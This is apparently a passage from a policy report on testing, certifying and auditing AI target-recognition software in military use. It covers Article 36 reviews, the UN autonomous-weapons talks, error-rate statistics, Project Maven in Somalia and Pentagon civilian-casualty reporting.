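Analysts also disagree over which systems the rules on autonomous weapons should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. The broader definition has a clear advantage for testing, because a false identification that reaches an officer through a program like Maven can kill as many people as one made inside a missile.

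### Legal reviews and British policy

Article 36 of Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify a test method or an error limit, and it doesn't require the state to publish the result. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

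Alan Backstrom, an engineer, and Ian Henderson, an Australian air force lawyer, examined these reviews in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012. They argued that lawyers, engineers and operators need to work together to review complex weapons. The lawyer has to understand how the force will use the weapon and help write operating instructions that allow for its technical limits. Secrecy makes this harder because the lawyer may not have access to all the details of the weapon's performance.

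Engineers define reliability as the probability that something works for a stated time under stated conditions. A lawyer who hears that a recogniser is "99% reliable" needs to ask what counted as working and under which conditions. The figure might describe launchers found, civilian vehicles correctly ignored, or days the system ran without crashing. A system that flags one civilian vehicle in 5,100 might be acceptable where launchers are 2% of traffic and unacceptable where they are 0.2%. An approval should state the places and base rates it covers, and lapse when the model changes.

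Britain, a party to Protocol I, added a policy for military AI in November 2024. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers testing and assurance throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for ethical risks. Like the American directive, it lets each project decide what level of performance is good enough, and it sets no common limit on false identifications.

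### The UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The expert group's working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained in January that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. A duty to test would most naturally rest on that language.

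The group made further changes to the June 2026 draft before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September. In a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed what the states had agreed. This included measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances. His account included no numerical limit on errors. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

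The conference ended on 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an error limit. Russia had already told the September meeting that states should decide for themselves how people control these weapons.

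### Whether a rule should set a number

None of these instruments sets a maximum rate of false identifications, but states have agreed on numerical limits for other weapons. A 1996 protocol to the same UN convention covers anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

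The share of a recogniser's flags that are correct depends on how much of the traffic consists of real targets, whereas a mine's timer works in much the same way wherever the mine lands. A treaty that let a weapon wrongly flag up to 1% of non-targets would permit one whose flags were correct 96% of the time in one district and 16% in another. A published limit might also look like permission to attack. The law requires an attacker to resolve doubt about each target, but a commander could be tempted to argue that passing the test was enough.

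A more workable rule would require each state to set a limit on the share of wrong identifications for every approved use, and to show that the system meets it in tests under the conditions of that use. Reviewers could then compare the test results with the limit. They would also need a rule against counting each frame as a separate trial, since otherwise almost any system could pass.

### Certification against human performance

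Cummings would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification." A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. Separately, the weapon's developers and the armed forces buying it would have to prove that it performs better than people. She would also end the American practice of protecting manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

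Her standard usefully compares the weapon with what soldiers actually do, but proving that a weapon meets it takes a large test. If people misidentify 1% of civilian vehicles and the machine 0.5%, a test would need about 3,700 vehicles for each to have an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. The people must have the same time and sensors they would have in combat, and they must be free to refuse. They should also be trained crews, because results from tired students at a screen would show very little about how such crews perform.

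Doing better than people isn't enough for PID either. In the 1,000-vehicle example, a machine that halved a human error rate of 1% would still flag about five civilian vehicles along with 19 launchers, so about one flag in five would be wrong. Cummings also conceded in 2019 that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision system would misidentify something. Certification can therefore cover the conditions tested, but not situations nobody foresaw.

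### The cost of testing and the cost of delay

Military developers can object that they can't afford tests on this scale, and that testing leaves the decision to people who make more mistakes in the meantime. Suppose soldiers misidentify the target in 4% of attacks and a new system would do so in 2%. If the system really is that good, then at 200 attacks a month, each month of delay means four more attacks on the wrong target, and people die as a result.

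Before the test, however, nobody knows whether the system is that good. Suppose it is instead wrong in 15% of attacks because the enemy's roads are full of unfamiliar lorries. Fielding it at once would then cause 22 more wrong attacks in the first month than leaving the soldiers to decide. On these figures, skipping a month of testing makes sense only if the chance that the system is good exceeds 22 / (22 + 4), or about 85%. The chance must be higher still if a bad system would stay in service longer than a month. Software errors also spread more widely than one soldier's mistakes, since every weapon with the same model can misidentify the same lorry. An enemy who discovers the weakness can exploit it. Gallego warns that adversaries could trigger incidents involving hastily fielded systems to make the United States lose its bases in allied countries.

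The test also costs less than staging 15,300 trials, because civilian vehicles are easy to find. A drone over a road carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour could film 15,300 of them in about 16 hours, though testers would need many roads and days to vary the sample. An analyst who spent 30 seconds checking each vehicle would need about 128 hours. Launchers, look-alikes and enemy countermeasures cost more, but the test needs far fewer of them.

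A second source of evidence can further reduce the number of test vehicles needed. The independent reviewer described earlier multiplies the odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher by 18. For that probability to reach 99% after review, the system can falsely flag no more than about one in 280 civilian vehicles. Showing this requires testing it on roughly 850 civilian vehicles without a false flag. The force must also test the reviewer, and the reduction disappears if the reviewer and the system make the same mistakes.

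Where launchers are very rare, a test with the 156,000 vehicles in the last row of the table may be impractical. The force can still use the software to point analysts towards vehicles worth a closer look, or restrict the weapon to an area without civilian traffic. For a ship's gun that fires only at fast objects closing on the ship, waiting for a perfect test could get the crew killed, so a shorter test within narrow limits is easier to defend. That reasoning doesn't justify a shorter test for a weapon that searches roads for lorries. If its developers can't test it enough to show how often it flags civilian vehicles, a commander has no basis for treating its flag as reasonable certainty.

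## How to audit identifications made in combat

A force has to keep counting a system's errors once the system is in use. This is harder than on a test range, where somebody knows what every vehicle is. After a strike, the vehicle is wreckage, often in enemy territory, and the people who knew what it was carrying may be dead.

### What to record

Suppose a weapon destroys a civilian lorry after its software identified the lorry as a launcher with a score of 0.97. An investigator needs several separate records to find out which part of the identification failed.

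| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original sensor data, with time, position and viewing angle | What the sensor could show, and whether a rerun gives the same label |
| Model version and settings | Which software to rerun, and which other attacks relied on it |
| Scores for every class, and the novelty detector's result | Whether the system gave any weight to "lorry" or should have rejected the image as unfamiliar |
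| Threshold and base-rate estimate, with who set each and when | How much doubt a person had accepted |
| Other evidence, with its source and date | Whether it was current and independent of the software |
| Reviewer's first identification, final action and the time of each | Whether the review added anything |
| Outcome, with the evidence for it | Whether the identification was right, and how sure anyone can be |

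The investigator first runs the stored model on the stored image. If the score is 0.97, as it was during the attack, the error came from the recogniser, and every other attack that relied on that version needs checking. If the score is 0.60, the weapon used different software or a different image from the one on file. A recording of the operator's screen is not enough for this test, because the software may have worked from a more detailed image.

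If the rerun confirms the 0.97 score but, according to the log, an officer lowered the threshold from 0.99 the evening before, the investigator has to ask why. If nobody changed the threshold, the fault may lie in other evidence, such as an outdated file like the one that apparently led to the Minab strike, or with a reviewer who approved the target after four seconds.

A missile that recognises its own target destroys its records when it hits, so auditors would need it to transmit at least its last image and confidence scores before impact. If jamming prevented that, the force would still have the model, threshold and search area from before the launch, but nobody could establish what the missile had detected.

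An office outside the unit should hold the records in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. Otherwise, an officer who lowered a threshold could also alter the entry that recorded the change.

American policy already requires some record-keeping. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025, describes a 2023 instruction to archive accurate data on operations as far as practicable, and to assess possible civilian harm however secret the operation. The report lists planning data, surveillance video and witness observations among the evidence assessors may use. It doesn't mention the scores or thresholds of targeting software.

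### Why a force's records overstate its accuracy

A force learns more about the objects it attacks than about other objects, but often it learns little even about the ones it attacks. In the 1,000-vehicle example, the recogniser flagged 19 launchers and 10 civilian vehicles and missed one launcher. Suppose the force attacks all 29. Investigators later discover that four were civilian, and the force presumes the other 25 were launchers. The missed launcher drives away, and nobody records it.

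| | True figure | Figure in the force's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged vehicles that were launchers | 19 of 29 (66%) | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| Launchers the system found | 19 of 20 (95%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |

Engineers who retrained the recogniser on these records would be teaching it that six civilian vehicles were launchers.

Forces have presumed that the people they killed were enemies. On 1 April 2018, an American air strike hit a vehicle near El Buur in central Somalia. The next day, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians (The Intercept, 2019). A year later, the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. A Pentagon investigation acknowledged both deaths but found that the strike had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

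In 2025, after civil society groups supplied more information, the command re-examined the footage with new methods and interviewed more people. It then accepted a third civilian death, that of a teenage boy. If the original total of five deaths was right, the official share of civilians among the dead rose from zero to 60% over seven years.

The standard of proof also biases the count of civilian casualties. According to the Department of War, assessors accept a report only if it is "more likely than not" that American operations caused civilian casualties. This may be fair for a single case, but it distorts the total. If each of ten strikes has a 40% chance of having harmed civilians, about four of them probably did, yet the official count is zero. The law requires a force to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian before an attack, but the same doubt can keep that person out of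 the count afterwards.

### Random reviews, outside records and ground visits

To find missed targets, a force has to keep images of vehicles it did not attack and review some of them. Suppose 71 of the 971 vehicles the recogniser left unflagged scored just below the threshold. Analysts could check all 71 and a random 90 of the other 900. Each launcher they found among the 90 would count as ten in the estimate, because they would have checked only one in ten of the lower-scoring vehicles. If there were only one launcher among the 900, the sample would probably miss it, so the force would need to combine results from many areas. Without evidence the recogniser lacked, such as later video or rocket launch locations, the analysts might also repeat its mistakes.

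Reviews of this kind can't show who was in the vehicles the force destroyed. Relatives, hospitals and local journalists may know, and outside groups collect what they report. The number of civilian deaths can differ from the number of false identifications, because a strike on a real launcher can kill a passer-by, and a lorry mistaken for a launcher may be empty. Outside records are most useful for checking identifications when they include the victims' names, ages and work, and what they were doing when the weapon hit them.

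Auditors can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many errors are on neither. If a force finds 12 wrongful strikes, a monitoring group finds 20, and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 20 / 8, or 30. Together the lists contain 24 strikes, so about six are missing from both. The method assumes that the force and the group find their cases independently, which was not true of the American campaign in Yemen in 2025. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that the group had referred all three incidents that the Pentagon accepted.

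Visits and interviews can reveal facts that aerial video does not. Amnesty International drew on interviews with 142 survivors of alleged American strikes in Somalia and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, according to The Nation. Africa Command had repeatedly said that its strikes killed no civilians. Amnesty did not choose the five strikes at random, so its result can't be scaled up to the whole campaign.

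A force could avoid this problem by choosing strikes at random and investigating each one fully, whether or not anyone had complained. It can visit some of the sites, though not all. The Pentagon's assessors used site visits and witness interviews to assess a 2018 operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, and accepted that the operation had killed eight civilians and injured 14.

### When to suspend a system

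A force needs to decide before a campaign how many errors will make it stop using the software. Suppose a commander has approved a system on the basis that 97% of its identifications will be right. In 50 attacks, the expected number of errors is 1.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is:

1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(50, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.017

C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 attacks are wrong. A system that met its standard would produce five or more errors less than 2% of the time, so five errors should trigger suspension and a review. The table shows how often the rule would work, including when only half of the errors are discovered.

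| True share of wrong identifications | Chance of an alarm in 50 attacks | Chance if half of the errors stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 6% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 57% | 10% |
| 20% | 98% | 57% |

The rule quickly catches a system with a very high error rate but usually misses one with twice the promised rate. A second rule, triggered by 12 or more errors in 200 attacks, has about the same rate of false alarms and would catch a 6% error rate 54% of the time. Hidden errors weaken any such rule. A force that counted unresolved cases as correct could avoid an alarm by not investigating, so the rule should also require suspension if too many cases remain unresolved.

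False alarms are also a problem. A system that met its standard would have a 29% chance of triggering at least one over 20 batches of 50 attacks. During a suspension, the force can still attack targets that people identify by other means. The review should check whether the errors have a common cause, such as one type of lorry. If they do, the software may be safe to use where that cause is absent.

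The pace of strikes is the bigger difficulty. In the first 38 days of the Iran war, American forces took less than four hours on average to strike 50 targets, while in Somalia 50 strikes took about five months in 2026. At the Iran pace, they would strike nearly 5,000 more targets before a two-week investigation ended. A force fighting that fast could instead assess a random 50 attacks each week and limit how many may await assessment. Some errors, such as a strike on a school, should prompt an immediate review without waiting for a fifth case.

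### Project Maven in Somalia

Outsiders have tried to measure the effect of targeting software without access to military records. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published with The Intercept in November, examined American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there. The study draws on a book about the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that the military introduced Maven's image recognition at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its developers had first trained it on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia.

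Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

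Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to 31 of 153, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

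The rules changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the requirement of near certainty. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each.

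Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the counting method may have changed partway through the later period.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 strikes may have had nothing to do with Maven, and Maven might have prevented harm in others. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to claims that it did, but the figures don't show that Maven caused the increase either. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Palantir could support that claim by using the military's records to compare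 strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

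Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated the strike, but never released the results.

Maven may have made no mistake in the engineers' sense, because a vehicle was there. If Barakat's account is right, somebody wrongly concluded that the people in it were lawful targets. Public sources don't show what label or score the software gave, whether the commander knew where the detection came from, or what other evidence he had. Barakat and NPR couldn't have asked for the software's output at the time, because Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

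### The Pentagon's count for 2025

The United States is one of very few countries whose armed forces publish an annual account of the civilians they have killed, a practice Airwars calls a positive example. The report on 2025, which reached Congress in August 2026, acknowledges that American operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243. All the casualties came from three air strikes in Yemen: in Sanaa, at the port of Ras Isa and near Saada.

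The military relied on intelligence, images and public sources. It did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because, it says, the area is contested. As of 1 February 2026, it was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen and three reports from Somalia. The report's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured near Saada, but its text reverses the two numbers. The total of 153 matches the table.

Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in Yemen, in at least 30 incidents. The Department of War attributes differences between its counts and those of outside groups to their different methods, to media reports and interviews that can be incomplete or inaccurate, and to planning data and intelligence that only it has. This extra information is an advantage, but it has not always led assessors to the right answer. The American-led coalition in Syria twice rejected reports about a strike on 18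 March 2019 as "non-credible", and according to Airwars it reopened the case only after widespread media attention. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn, 2026) objects that the new report leaves dozens of victims from 2025 unaccounted for.

The total also depends on who is classified as a civilian. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the count excludes everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Pentagon reports no probable civilian casualties from those operations and refers readers to its legal manual for the difference between civilians and combatants.

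Under the 2023 instruction, one purpose of an assessment is to find the causes of civilian harm, but none of the three Yemen entries explains why civilians died. This is the main gap for an audit of identifications, because readers can't tell whether someone mistook a civilian site for a military one, correctly identified a target and accepted the deaths, or misjudged how many people were there. The entries also don't disclose whether software had any part in choosing the targets.

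### Cuts to the civilian-protection programme

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office best placed to answer such questions, has lost most of its staff. The Pentagon opened it after adopting a plan in 2022 of 133 actions to reduce and investigate civilian harm. The Department of War Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025. That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. In May, the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it.

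As of April 2026, Hegseth had announced no decision, but the work had largely stopped. The Army ended funding for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025. The inspector general concluded that the department might not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have.

Two of the unfinished tasks relate directly to positive identification (PID). The regional commands still needed common standards for their PID policies, and the inspector general recommended giving them a sample policy. The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty, but the inspector general judged that the Joint Staff's work did not meet the plan's intent. Without common terms, an auditor can't easily compare one command's "reasonable certainty" with another's.

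Pentagon officials dispute much of this. The under secretary for policy said reviews of the centre and the policy were under way, and saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal duties and already shared lessons with the commands. The inspector general answered that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. According to Airwars, Hegseth told Congress in May that no country takes more measures to minimise civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) connects the cuts to Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality".

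Lawmakers were not persuaded. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader that the department was "in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine colleagues wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply (The Intercept, 2026). Staff also warned the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions, which gives commanders a practical reason to object.

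*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and has developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of assessments, said the department had kept a small part of the programme mostly so it could claim to follow the law.

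An AI assistant could help nine people with a large backlog by matching reports of deaths with records of strikes. It can't interview witnesses, and any gaps in the files would limit what it could match. If it learned from past decisions, it might learn to reject reports like those about El Buur. The centre could test for this by running it on the evidence available in 2018 and checking whether it closes the El Buur case.

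The reaction to civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the programme, according to Rose and Allam's August 2026 report, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. The inspector general can still examine targeting, and in May opened an evaluation of how Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, selects its targets.

### Secrecy and independent review

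Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. An enemy who had a copy of the model and knew its threshold could adjust the camouflage on his launchers until they scored below that threshold. Sensor data can reveal where a drone was and how much its sensors can detect.

Those reasons don't apply to every fact about a strike. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December. In 2025, the command stopped including casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm when it announced strikes. It withholds details of "units and assets" for operations security, according to its press releases quoted in *US Africa Command Launches 82nd Airstrike in Somalia Of the Year* (2026). Disclosing the number of people killed, or that the command is looking into a civilian death, need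 not identify a unit or an aircraft.

Review by the military alone is also a weak check. The 2023 instruction bars anyone directly involved in a strike from assessing it, but the assessors may still work for the commander who ordered it. An inspector general is more independent of the commander, though the administration has fired several across the government. Outside monitors are independent but can't see the scores, the thresholds or the intelligence.

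A workable arrangement would let security-cleared reviewers outside the chain of command choose which strikes to sample and see the full records of each. They could also take evidence from groups such as Airwars without showing those groups classified files. After a delay, the force would publish the number of attacks that relied on software, how many of the sampled identifications were right, wrong or unresolved, and whether an alarm had led to a suspension. Publishing that six of 50 identifications were wrong, for example, would not reveal to an enemy the confidence score required for an attack on a lorry.
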